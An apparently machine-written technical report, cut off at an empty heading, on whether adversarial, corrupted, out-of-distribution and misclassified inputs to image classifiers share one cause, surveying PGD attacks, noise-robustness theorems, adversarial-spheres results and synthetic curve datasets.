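# Do adversarial, corrupted, out-of-distribution and misclassified inputs share one cause?

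## The four kinds of erroneous input and what a shared cause would mean

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "horse". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and they fail on four kinds of input. They mislabel some pictures of the sort they learned from (ordinary misclassifications), pictures degraded by noise, blur or fog (corrupted inputs), and pictures that someone has altered very slightly to cause an error (adversarial examples). They also put labels on pictures that come from a different source than their training data (out-of-distribution inputs).

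Separate groups of researchers work on these failures, with separate test sets and remedies. Since 2016 some have argued that two or more of the four are the same phenomenon, while others have argued that they only look alike. If there is one cause, methods that reduce one kind of failure should also help with the others. Most of the evidence comes from image classification and may not apply to other learned systems.

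### From picture to label

To a computer a picture is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a much-used collection of small photographs in ten classes, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, so each picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A network passes the numbers through a series of layers. The last layer but one, called the penultimate layer, produces a vector of features, and the final layer turns the features into one raw score per label. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

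$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier outputs the label with the largest $p_k$. Researchers often use this value, the maximum softmax probability, as a confidence score, but it is a rough one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that a small addition to one logit can change the probabilities a lot, because the exponential grows so fast. The probabilities must also add up to one over the listed labels, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

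Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower its loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are on labelled pictures. Those pictures are a sample from the training distribution, which is roughly the mixture of cameras, places and subjects that produced them. The classifier is usually tested on new pictures from the same distribution, but the pictures it receives in use may come from a different one.

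### One photograph, four ways to fail

Take a classifier with only three labels, cat, dog and horse, and a photograph of a dog.

If the photograph comes from the same source as the training pictures, nobody has altered it, and the classifier wrongly outputs "cat", the error is an ordinary misclassification. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) lists some possible reasons: the picture may hold too little evidence of its true class, the model may fit the data poorly, or the picture may vary in a way that nobody yet counts as a change of distribution.

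A photograph of the dog in fog is a corrupted input. A person still sees a dog, so the correct label has not changed, and nobody meant to deceive the network. The standard tests are ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from two existing photograph collections. They applied 15 types of corruption from four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts) at five severities each, using an algorithm to generate the fog, frost and snow. This gives 75 damaged versions of every test photograph. They ask others not to train on these corruptions, so that the score measures how well a network handles unfamiliar damage. Some corruptions are harder than others (fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does), so they sum a network's error on each corruption over the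 five severities and divide it by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network.

The scores depend on seemingly harmless details. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested one ImageNet model under the heaviest Gaussian noise. The model classified 57% of images correctly when they added the noise in memory, but 10% when they used the published files, which differ only by light JPEG compression.

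If an otter replaces the dog, the picture may be perfectly sharp, but "otter" is not on the classifier's list, so every label it can give is wrong. This is a new-class input. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a model should make no prediction in such a case. A cartoon of a dog, or a dog of a breed missing from the training data, is also out-of-distribution, but it has a correct label. This is a shifted input, meaning a known class from a changed source or setting. The literature calls the change of class semantic shift and the change of source or setting covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes, so an input such as a cartoon otter can show both.

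Finally, even when the classifier labels the clear photograph correctly, somebody can search for a change, too small for a person to notice, that turns the output into "horse". The altered photograph is an adversarial example. Researchers have known of the effect since 2013, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces it with the usual example, two pictures of a panda that look identical but get different labels.

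The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that uses only the gradients of the loss. The attacker fixes a limit, for instance that no colour value may move by more than 8 steps out of 255. The gradient gives, for every colour value in the picture, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The attacker moves all of them a small step $\alpha$ in those directions, pulls back any that have passed the limit, and repeats:

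$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $L$ is the loss, and $\Pi$ is the operation that pulls the picture back into the allowed range. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an attack that takes a single large step, so it needs less computation.

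### Outcome, source and search

The definitions do not divide up one field by one principle.

| Kind | The photograph | What makes it one | Model wrong by definition? | Correct label on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misclassification | Unaltered dog, labelled "cat" | The outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Corrupted input | Dog in fog | The source | No | Yes |
| Other shifted input | Cartoon dog | The source | No | Yes |
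| New-class input | Otter | The source | Yes | No |
| Adversarial example | Dog with an invisible change | A successful search | Yes | Yes |

Whether an input is misclassified depends on the model, but a foggy picture of a dog is corrupted whichever model classifies it. Jaeger and colleagues similarly distinguish a "failure label", which depends on the classifier, from an "outlier label", which does not. They criticize much work on out-of-distribution detection for promising to find failures but testing only for outliers. A study of what causes errors therefore has to exclude corrupted pictures that the network labels correctly. Gorbett and Blanchard (2020) excluded them when they assembled examples of all four kinds for *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*. Studies that compare whole datasets include these pictures, so their results are at least partly about something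 other than errors.

Ford and colleagues provide a common vocabulary by defining the error set $E$ as all the points of the input space that a classifier gets wrong. Let $p$ be the distribution of natural pictures and $q$ the distribution of pictures with some random corruption. Corruption robustness is then $P_{x\sim q}[x \notin E]$, the chance that a random corrupted picture is not an error. Adversarial robustness is $P_{x\sim p}[d(x,E) > \epsilon]$, the chance that a natural picture has no error within distance $\epsilon$ of it. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe this difference as one between average-case and worst-case performance. The notation needs a correct label for every point, and Ford and colleagues get one by assuming that a perturbed picture keeps the label of the original. That assumption works for fog and for PGD attacks, but it doesn't cover an otter shown to a classifier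 with no otter class, which belongs to $E$ only by the convention that any label is wrong for it.

In this vocabulary, all four kinds of failure land in $E$, but that doesn't explain them. The open questions are why $E$ lies where it does and whether the regions that fog, otters and PGD reach have the same explanation.

The kinds also overlap. Every corrupted input is also a shifted input. A misclassified photograph has distance zero to the error set, so adversarial robustness, as defined above, cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists adversarial examples as covariate shifts, along with changes of style. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) agrees but adds that the shift is artificial and usually aimed at one particular model.

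Researchers disagree about what "out-of-distribution" means. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) objects to flagging shifted pictures of known classes, because a good model ought to generalise to them. Averly and Chao instead use a criterion based on whether the model's prediction is right, as *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) reports. Their criterion is sensible for deciding which inputs to reject, but it makes "out-of-distribution" another name for "misclassified", so it unites two of the four kinds by definition, before anyone has examined a network.

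### Four claims under one name

Researchers linked the four kinds of input gradually. In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel called detecting misclassified inputs and detecting out-of-distribution inputs "two related problems" and used the maximum softmax probability for both, leaving adversarial examples to a separate work. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". In 2019 Ford and colleagues called adversarial examples and errors in random noise "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". In 2020 Gorbett and Blanchard used a single linear detector to separate all four kinds from correctly classified images, and described their work as the first to do so. In 2025 Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues wrote of the "shared underlying nature" of misclassified, out-of-distribution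 and adversarial inputs in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*.

These authors don't all mean the same thing by "one cause". The phrase can stand for at least four claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

Errors of one kind may mathematically imply errors of another. A trivial example is that if no error lies within distance $\epsilon$ of a picture, then no random noise shorter than $\epsilon$ can produce one. This result is of little use because the noise in these experiments typically moves a picture much further than an attacker needs to. The theorems of interest show that errors under heavy noise imply adversarial examples close to the original picture. Supporting such a claim requires a proof and some reason to think that real pictures and networks meet its assumptions. A single model that meets those assumptions and makes many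 errors of the first kind but none of the second would refute the claim.

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites a proof that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Adversarial examples therefore do not in general imply errors on noisy inputs, even if the reverse is true.

If the assumptions fail, the theorem no longer applies, though the effect may still occur. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) concludes that real image classes are too tightly localised to meet the assumptions of one family of these theorems. Attacks still got easier as resolution rose. On one dataset, the average squared change per pixel in untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, fell from $6.67\times10^{-4}$ at resolution 64 to $4.32\times10^{-5}$ at resolution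 400, about a fifteenth of the earlier value. The number of dimensions does seem to matter for real images, but those theorems cannot explain the effect.

The errors may share a mechanism, meaning that something in the data, the training or the network produces all of them. This is what most people would call a cause, and it is the hardest claim to establish. Good evidence comes from weakening the proposed mechanism, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether errors of every kind become rarer. If one kind persists after the mechanism is removed, it has another source. The mechanism must also be specific enough to predict particular errors, unlike "the network has learned its task imperfectly", which is consistent with any error.

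In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism for errors on inputs from new classes. Training rewards a network only for features that distinguish the training classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of the dogs largely overlapped with those of the cats, because training had not required the network to distinguish the two. This explains the dog result well enough, but it would take a separate experiment to find out whether it also explains why a network classifies a cat as a truck after an invisible change to the image.

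**Remedy.** One treatment may reduce all the errors. Two treatments recur in this literature. Adversarial training looks for adversarial examples during training, usually with PGD, and trains the network on them; Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over a maximum,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where the attacker picks the worst change $\delta$ within the allowed set $S$ and the trainer picks parameters that keep even that loss low. Noise augmentation is simpler, and consists of adding random Gaussian noise to the training pictures. If a treatment aimed at one kind of error also lowers the others, by more than a general gain in accuracy would explain, the claim gains support. It loses support if another kind stays put or gets worse.

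A shared remedy is still weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because a change in training alters many things in a network at once. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence against adversarial inputs that attackers had already got around, still made a network's predictions substantially steadier under common, unplanned perturbations. Remedies are also hard to compare when the input belongs to a new class. A treatment that keeps the same list of labels can't make the label on the otter correct. It can at most lower the network's confidence, so a "reduction in errors" means something different for otters than for foggy dogs.

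The errors may share a **signature**, meaning that a single measurement on the network reveals them all. Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Tests of out-of-distribution detection compare unusual inputs with ordinary ones instead. For example, in Li and colleagues' test on unseen dogs, a detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

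If all four kinds of input shared a signature, a detector's output should move in the same direction for each of them, but it doesn't always. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) tested out-of-distribution detectors on attacked pictures. On an ImageNet network, four of them scored between 0.66 and 0.74 against the one-step FGSM attack, but about 0.002 or less against PGD. Guessing would score 0.5, and a score near zero means that the detector ranked the PGD picture as more normal than the clean one in almost every pair.

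Being able to tell two kinds of input apart easily is weaker evidence against a shared signature. *USAD* (2026) compared batches of PGD examples with batches from CIFAR-10.1, a test set with a mild natural shift, and one of its statistics separated them with an AUROC of 0.9996. But most CIFAR-10.1 images are classified correctly, and even two kinds of error that differ could share another property that correct cases lack.

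Even if one score picked out every kind of erroneous input, it could be detecting a shared symptom rather than a shared cause. Capelli and colleagues infer a "shared underlying nature" from the fact that classification becomes unreliable in all three of their cases, but a shared effect tells us little about its cause. Li and colleagues separate doubt about which listed label is right from doubt about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. The maximum softmax probability combines the two. A dim photograph can produce a low score because it might show a dog or a cat, and a photograph of an otter can produce one because the network wasn't trained on otters. It's also possible that only the correctly classified inputs resemble each other. Gorbett and Blanchard started from the observation that a network's internal activity looked distinctive when it classified a picture correctly.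 If correct cases form a compact group, a detector can flag everything outside that group, and the errors it catches need not have anything else in common.

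## Errors in random noise and the nearest adversarial example

Gaussian noise changes each colour value in a picture by a random number drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Unlike adversarial changes, noise strong enough to make networks err is usually visible to people. Ford and colleagues nevertheless argue that a network's error rate in noise predicts roughly how far from a picture attackers find adversarial examples. They support this with a formula that is exact for linear models, with measurements on neural networks, and with a theorem about Gaussian distributions.

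### The formula for a flat boundary

A linear classifier has a flat boundary between its right and wrong answers. Let $x_0$ be a clean picture that the classifier labels correctly, $d$ its distance from the boundary, and $w$ the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary that points to the correct side. We assume that noise does not change the correct label, so the error set is the half-space beyond the boundary.

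Now add noise $z$. The noisy picture is an error exactly when the noise moves it by more than $d$ against $w$, that is, when $w\cdot z < -d$. The number $w\cdot z$ is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, and the squares of the weights add up to one, so it is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. Write $\mu$ for the error rate in noise and $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Then

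$$\mu = P(w\cdot z < -d) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

When the error rate $\mu$ is below one half, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative, so $d$ is positive. Ford and colleagues give the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)\approx -2.33$, the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.23.

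The squared length of the noise is a sum of $n$ squares that average $\sigma^2$ each, so a typical noisy picture lies $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ from the clean one. In three dimensions that is 0.17, less than the distance of 0.23 to the boundary, where the nearest error lies. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture it is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the boundary. Only the part of the noise along $w$ can change the label, and that part is around 0.1 in any number of dimensions. Nearly all of the noise is therefore in directions that don't affect the output, whereas an attacker can put the whole change along $w$. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of length 0.23 moves each colour value by about one step out of 255, which is too small to see. A linear classifier that fails on one in a hundred visibly noisy pictures can therefore also be made to fail by an invisible change.

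### Measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks

A neural network's boundary isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues measured how far real networks depart from the formula. For each test picture, they found the σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the error nearest to the clean picture. If the boundary were flat, the distance to that error would always be 2.33 times σ. They tested networks trained with and without noise augmentation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most medians for groups of 50 pictures fell close to the predicted line. PGD can miss nearer errors, so the measured distances are upper estimates. The search also stopped at distance 1, so it couldn't measure how far away more distant errors were.

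Some single pictures are more informative than the medians. The network mislabelled about 1.7% of the noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 picture at σ = 0.05. From that rate, the formula puts the nearest error at a distance of about 0.11, and PGD found one at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the mislabelled copies. Averaging cancels most of the noise, so the result lay only 0.33 from the clean picture, compared with about 2.8 for a typical noisy copy, but the network still mislabelled it. This would happen if the errors filled a half-space, because they would all share a shift in one direction and averaging preserves that shift. If the errors had been isolated pockets scattered in all directions, their average would probably have been labelled correctly. For this picture, at least, the errors in noise and the adversarial example seem to belong to one region.

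Other pictures fit the formula less well. At σ = 0.08 an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle". By the formula, the nearest poodle error should then be at 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, a reasonable match. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri" at 0.024. A flat boundary that close would put about 38% of the noisy copies on the wrong side. Unless the network mislabelled that many, its error set around the panda is not a half-space. For another CIFAR-10 picture, the printed figures are inconsistent. An error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04 should put the nearest error at 0.115, not at the stated 0.081. A rate of 2.1% would give 0.081, so the decimal point may be misplaced. PGD found an error at 0.159. Ford and colleagues also show two-dimensional slices through the input space in which the boundary near two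 random errors does not come close to the clean picture.

Adversarial training caused the largest departures from the relationship between a network's performance in noise and the distance to its nearest errors. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's nearest errors were farther away than its performance in noise predicted. On MNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits, the relationship did not hold. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists small perturbations, but under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. Under "pepper" noise, it classified 27.5% correctly, against 81.4% for the ordinary network.

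Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding, because the network has apparently learned to treat each pixel as either black or white. If the threshold is halfway, an attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.3 can never push a black pixel across it. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about one black pixel in 21 across, so the network receives a digit covered in white specks. Thresholding violates the formula's assumption of a flat boundary, so this example does not refute the formula. It shows that training can produce a network that errs often in noise but withstands small deliberate changes, so the link between the two depends on the shape of the boundary.

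### What the isoperimetric inequality bounds

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, needs no assumption about the boundary's shape. Its best-known relative concerns fences: of all plots of land with a given area, a round one needs the least fence. In the Gaussian version, area becomes the probability that a random point falls in a set, and the fence becomes the extra probability gained by adding every point within distance ε of the set. Half-spaces take the place of round plots. If $q$ is the distribution of noisy copies of $x_0$ and the error set $E$ has probability $\mu<\tfrac12$ under $q$, then

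$$P_{x\sim q}\big[d(x,E)\le\epsilon\big] \;\ge\; \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $\epsilon=-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ the right-hand side is $\Phi(0)=\tfrac12$, so at least half of all noisy copies lie within that distance of an error. The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is therefore at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, with equality when the error set is a half-space. This holds for any classifier, because the only distribution in the theorem is that of the noise, which the experimenter chooses.

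Ford and colleagues checked how close networks come to this limit. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and ran PGD from every copy. For all five networks, the median distance was already close to the largest value possible at the network's error rate. The median distance around noisy pictures can therefore grow much larger only if the network makes fewer errors in noise. Even with heavy noise of σ = 0.6, the error rate has to fall below $10^{-15}$ before the median distance can exceed 5.

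The theorem's limit is the same expression as the distance in the linear formula, but the theorem bounds the distance to the nearest error from the noisy pictures, while the formula gives it from the clean one. These two distances can be very different, as a counterexample constructed for this report shows. It still uses σ = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, and its errors are all the points more than 5.71 from the clean picture. The lengths of the noise vectors cluster around 5.54, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so 1% of noisy copies still fail. A typical noisy copy is about 0.17 from the nearest error, within the theorem's limit of 0.23. The clean picture is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times as far as it would be with a flat boundary and the same error rate.

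Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an error set shaped like the outside of a ball, but the counterexample shows the limits of what Ford and colleagues proved, which is that errors in noise imply adversarial examples of noisy pictures. Their finding that clean pictures also have adversarial examples nearby comes from measuring particular networks, whose boundaries happen to be flat enough.

### Nearby errors that noise does not find

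The implication in the other direction is weak in practice. A picture can have an error very close to it and still survive thousands of random perturbations, as Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, showed. They again assume a flat boundary, at distance ε from the picture, and draw the perturbations evenly from a ball of radius δ around it. The probability that one of them changes the label is at most

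$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2},$$

which shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions $n$ grows.

They trained small networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and found successful attacks on about 90% of the test pictures. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those pictures. When the perturbations were up to five times as long as the smallest successful attack, at least one of the 2,000 changed the label for only 2.57% of the pictures. At up to ten times the length, the share was 40.57%. For a standard ImageNet network with much larger pictures, the share was 2.5% at ten times the length, although attacks worked on 94.2% of the pictures.

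These results are consistent with those of Ford and colleagues, because the same geometry explains both. With a flat boundary, noise has to be $\sqrt{n}/2.33$ times as long as the distance to the nearest error before it causes 1% errors. That is about 24 times for CIFAR-10 and about 167 times for ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so perturbations of five or ten times the distance are too short. Finding no errors under mild noise is therefore poor evidence that no adversarial example is near. Sutton and colleagues also describe a classifier whose boundary gets ever closer to the typical data point as the number of dimensions increases. Random perturbations find its errors at a steady rate in any number of dimensions, so random tests miss adversarial examples because of the gap between the data and the boundary.

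Their CIFAR-10 figures don't exactly fit a flat boundary. For random perturbations ten times as long as the adversarial ones, their bound allows about one change of label in ten million, so 2,000 attempts per picture should succeed on at most 0.02% of pictures. The reported figure is 40.57%. Either the attack often missed the nearest error, or the boundaries bend so that random perturbations cross them more easily. If the nearest errors were about 1.6 times closer than those the attack found, that alone would explain most of the difference. A weak attack is plausible because a single gradient direction may not lead to the closest error.

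### From errors on clean data to nearby errors

So far the errors that imply adversarial examples have been errors in noise. It would be a stronger result if ordinary misclassifications of unaltered inputs implied them too. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, proved this for an artificial dataset. The data lie evenly on two concentric spheres in $n$ dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which sphere a point belongs to. If a classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, then the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order

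$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}.$$

The reason is again isoperimetric. Errors are farthest from other points when they form a cap around a pole. But almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a cap that holds even 1% of the surface reaches nearly to the equator, and most points are close to it. In 500 dimensions, reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000, from 1% to one in ten million, only increases the typical distance to the cap from about 0.10 to about 0.23.

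Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million random test points. PGD, restricted to points on the sphere, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. These adversarial examples lie on the data manifold (the thin region that the data come from), so leaving the manifold cannot explain these errors on this dataset. The researchers then trained 60 networks with three architectures and five training set sizes. All of them came close to the theoretical limit as long as their error rates were high enough to measure.

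On the spheres, ordinary misclassifications and adversarial examples are the same errors. A typical misclassified point has correctly classified points very near it, so an attacker could have found it by starting from one of those. Gilmer and colleagues infer that no detector could recognise an adversarial example there by signs of tampering. If the two kinds of error were also the same for photographs, that would be a strong form of the common-cause claim.

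They doubted that the sphere theorem would carry over so simply to real data. For MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical error set by cutting off a half-space along the direction in which the digits vary most. This set contains 1% of the digits and lies an average of 6.59 from them. Errors can be rare and still be far from most digits because MNIST varies mostly along a few directions, unlike a sphere, which varies equally in all of them. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. The network's errors are about five times closer than its error rate requires, and the sphere theorem cannot explain the difference. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that high-dimensional geometry can put small error sets close to many points but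 that the geometry of real data complicates this.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replace the spheres with an assumption meant to be closer to photographs. They suppose that a smooth function, the generator, turns a list of $k$ random Gaussian numbers into a picture. Smooth means here that a change of length $t$ in the list changes the picture by at most $Lt$. If no class takes up more than half of the data, the share of pictures within distance η of a different label is at least

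$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/2L^2}.$$

At η = 2L this is 83%. If the pictures are scaled so that their typical length is about $\sqrt{k}$, a change of 2L is small compared with that length when $k$ is large and $L$ is not.

This theorem resembles the one for the spheres, but it starts from the proportions of the classes, not from an error rate. It also applies to a perfect classifier, for which the nearby change of label would be a real change of class, not an error. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if photographs came from a smooth generator with very many random inputs, small changes would also alter what a human observer sees. If human vision withstands such changes, photographs do not have that kind of distribution. The theorem does not derive one kind of mistake from another. Error rates appear only in a further result, which states that two classifiers with few errors share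 many of the perturbations that change their labels.

The measured distances are also far below the limit. For CIFAR-10, with a generator that takes 100 random inputs standing in for the real data, the theorem implies that a change of at most 10% of a picture's length can alter the label of a quarter of pictures. On three networks, a quarter of pictures could be attacked within 0.02% to 0.2% of their length, which is 50 to 500 times smaller. When attacks could use only pictures that the generator can produce, the distances rose to between 0.5% and 0.8%. Fawzi and colleagues prove that any classifier can be modified, with no loss of accuracy on the generator's pictures, so that attacks that leave those pictures need at least half the distance of attacks that stay among them. For the ordinary networks, the ratio was about one twentieth to one thirtieth. Most of their weakness therefore comes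 from how they label points off the data manifold, and the theorem does not make that part of the weakness unavoidable.

The nearest adversarial example to a real photograph is much closer than the results for the spheres and the generator require, so this kind of geometry could contribute to adversarial examples without being their main cause.

### Implication and cause

For a linear classifier, the formula can be used to calculate the error rate in noise from the distance to the boundary, or the reverse. Both quantities depend on where the boundary lies, and neither causes the other, so in this sense "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon" is a fair description. The formula cannot explain why training puts the boundary so close. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their theorem for the spheres, which replaces the question of why adversarial examples exist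 with the question of why a classifier makes any errors.

The formula is also limited to independent Gaussian noise, whereas fog or a change of contrast moves a picture in a few particular directions. It doesn't apply to new-class inputs such as the otter, which have no clean, correctly labelled original from which to measure a distance.

Gilmer and colleagues traced the source of the errors on the spheres by training a simpler network. Its boundary is always an ellipsoid, described by 500 coefficients, and it classifies every point correctly exactly when all the coefficients are between $1/1.3^2$ (about 0.59) and 1. Trained on a practically unlimited supply of points, the network became perfect, so it had no adversarial examples. Trained on one million points, it made no errors in 20 million random tests, but most of its coefficients were outside the range. The coefficients that were too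 large and those that were too small cancelled each other out on a typical point, but an attacker could choose points where they did not.

The researchers then started a network from a perfect solution and trained it further. Its average loss fell but its worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps attacks succeeded again. In this experiment, the errors came from limited data and a training objective that rewards average performance. High-dimensional geometry only ensured that these errors were near almost every point.

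Other work on the spheres supports this reading. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a classifier built on a graph that links any two points closer together than a threshold. In high dimensions, nearly all pairs of points on the inner sphere are about $\sqrt2$ apart and pairs on the outer sphere are farther apart, so a suitable threshold links the inner points to each other and leaves the outer ones isolated. Small perturbations do not change these links, so the classifier is nearly perfect even under attack. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives a general method for turning an accurate classifier into a provably robust one. On the spheres, under favourable conditions, its guarantee is within a moderate factor of the isoperimetric optimum. Robust classifiers therefore exist for this data, and the failures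 of ordinary networks on it must be explained by how those networks learn.

There are several candidate explanations for real classifiers. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) suggests an early one, that classifiers are not flexible enough for the difficulty of their task. When a limited family of classifiers can't easily tell the classes apart, every accurate member of the family has its boundary close to the data. The ellipsoid network is a reason not to generalise this explanation, because it was flexible enough to represent a perfect solution and still moved away from one.

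*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives a more recent geometric account. It defines a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as all the inputs that the network confidently labels as that class. On CIFAR-10 this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, and it includes pictures that look like pure noise to a person. For ImageNet-sized pictures the figure is about 135,000 of 150,528. If every class extends in almost every dimension, any picture is close to every class, and an attacker needs only a small change to reach another class. On this account, networks whose perceptual manifolds have fewer dimensions should be more robust.

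This fits the half-space picture, because a half-space extends in every dimension. The same property would also account for both adversarial examples and confident labels on meaningless inputs. But it describes the shape of the regions, and a correlation between their dimension and robustness would not show which causes the other. It also doesn't explain why training leaves the regions so large. One possible reason is that the network never sees a noise image labelled "not a cat", so nothing in training pushes it to exclude such images.

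An experiment that changes the geometry gives better evidence about causes. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) attribute this vulnerability to how ordinary training arranges pictures inside the network. They trained networks one layer at a time, with a loss that controls the ratio of the distance between pictures of different classes to the distance between pictures of the same class in each layer. This keeps each class compact and separate from the others. Under both FGSM attacks and Gaussian noise, accuracy held up better than in a network with ordinary training, and it held up best when they read the answer from the deeper layers.

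If the two kinds of error share a mechanism, they should become rarer together, as they did here. The evidence is still thin, because layer-by-layer training changes much more than the distances between classes, FGSM is a weak attack, and Ren and colleagues worked mainly with small, fully connected networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 images reduced to 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. A network can gain robustness on such images in ways that do not carry over to photographs, as the thresholding network did.

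## Ordinary mistakes and adversarial ones compared where the true boundary is known

On the concentric spheres, ordinary misclassifications and adversarial examples were the same errors. Nobody can check this directly for photographs, because nobody knows exactly where one class ends and the next begins, or whether a slightly altered picture is still one that a camera could have taken. Kindermans and Staats (2022) avoided both problems in *When adversarial examples are excusable* by generating their own pictures. They call a mistake excusable if a person would also find the picture hard.

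### Curves that may or may not cross themselves

Their Squiggles dataset consists of 60-by-60-pixel greyscale pictures. Each shows one curve on an empty background, and the network has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a list of random numbers called the latent code. In SineNet, the version they studied most closely, the code has 1,200 numbers, which set the height, width, frequency and phase of 300 sine waves. The program adds up the waves, computes 100 points along the resulting curve, joins them with straight lines and checks whether any of the lines cross. That check supplies the label, so there are no labelling mistakes. The program then shades each pixel according to its distance from the nearest of the 100 points.

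Every step except the check is differentiable, so the experimenters can calculate how a small change to the code affects the picture and the network's loss, and can run PGD on the code instead of the pixels. A changed code still produces a curve that the program could have drawn, so the picture stays on the data manifold. Changing the pixels can add faint marks where the program would never put any. The program also recomputes the label after each change to the code, so Kindermans and Staats don't have to assume, as Ford and colleagues did, that a small change doesn't change the correct label.

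A ResNet-34, a common convolutional network, classified 98.75% of new curves correctly after training on about 66 million curves, each used only once. Always answering "no crossing" would have scored 65%. The task needs a lot of data, since the same network reached only 89.35% with about 33,000 training curves and 97.95% with about two million.

### How close the mistakes are to the boundary

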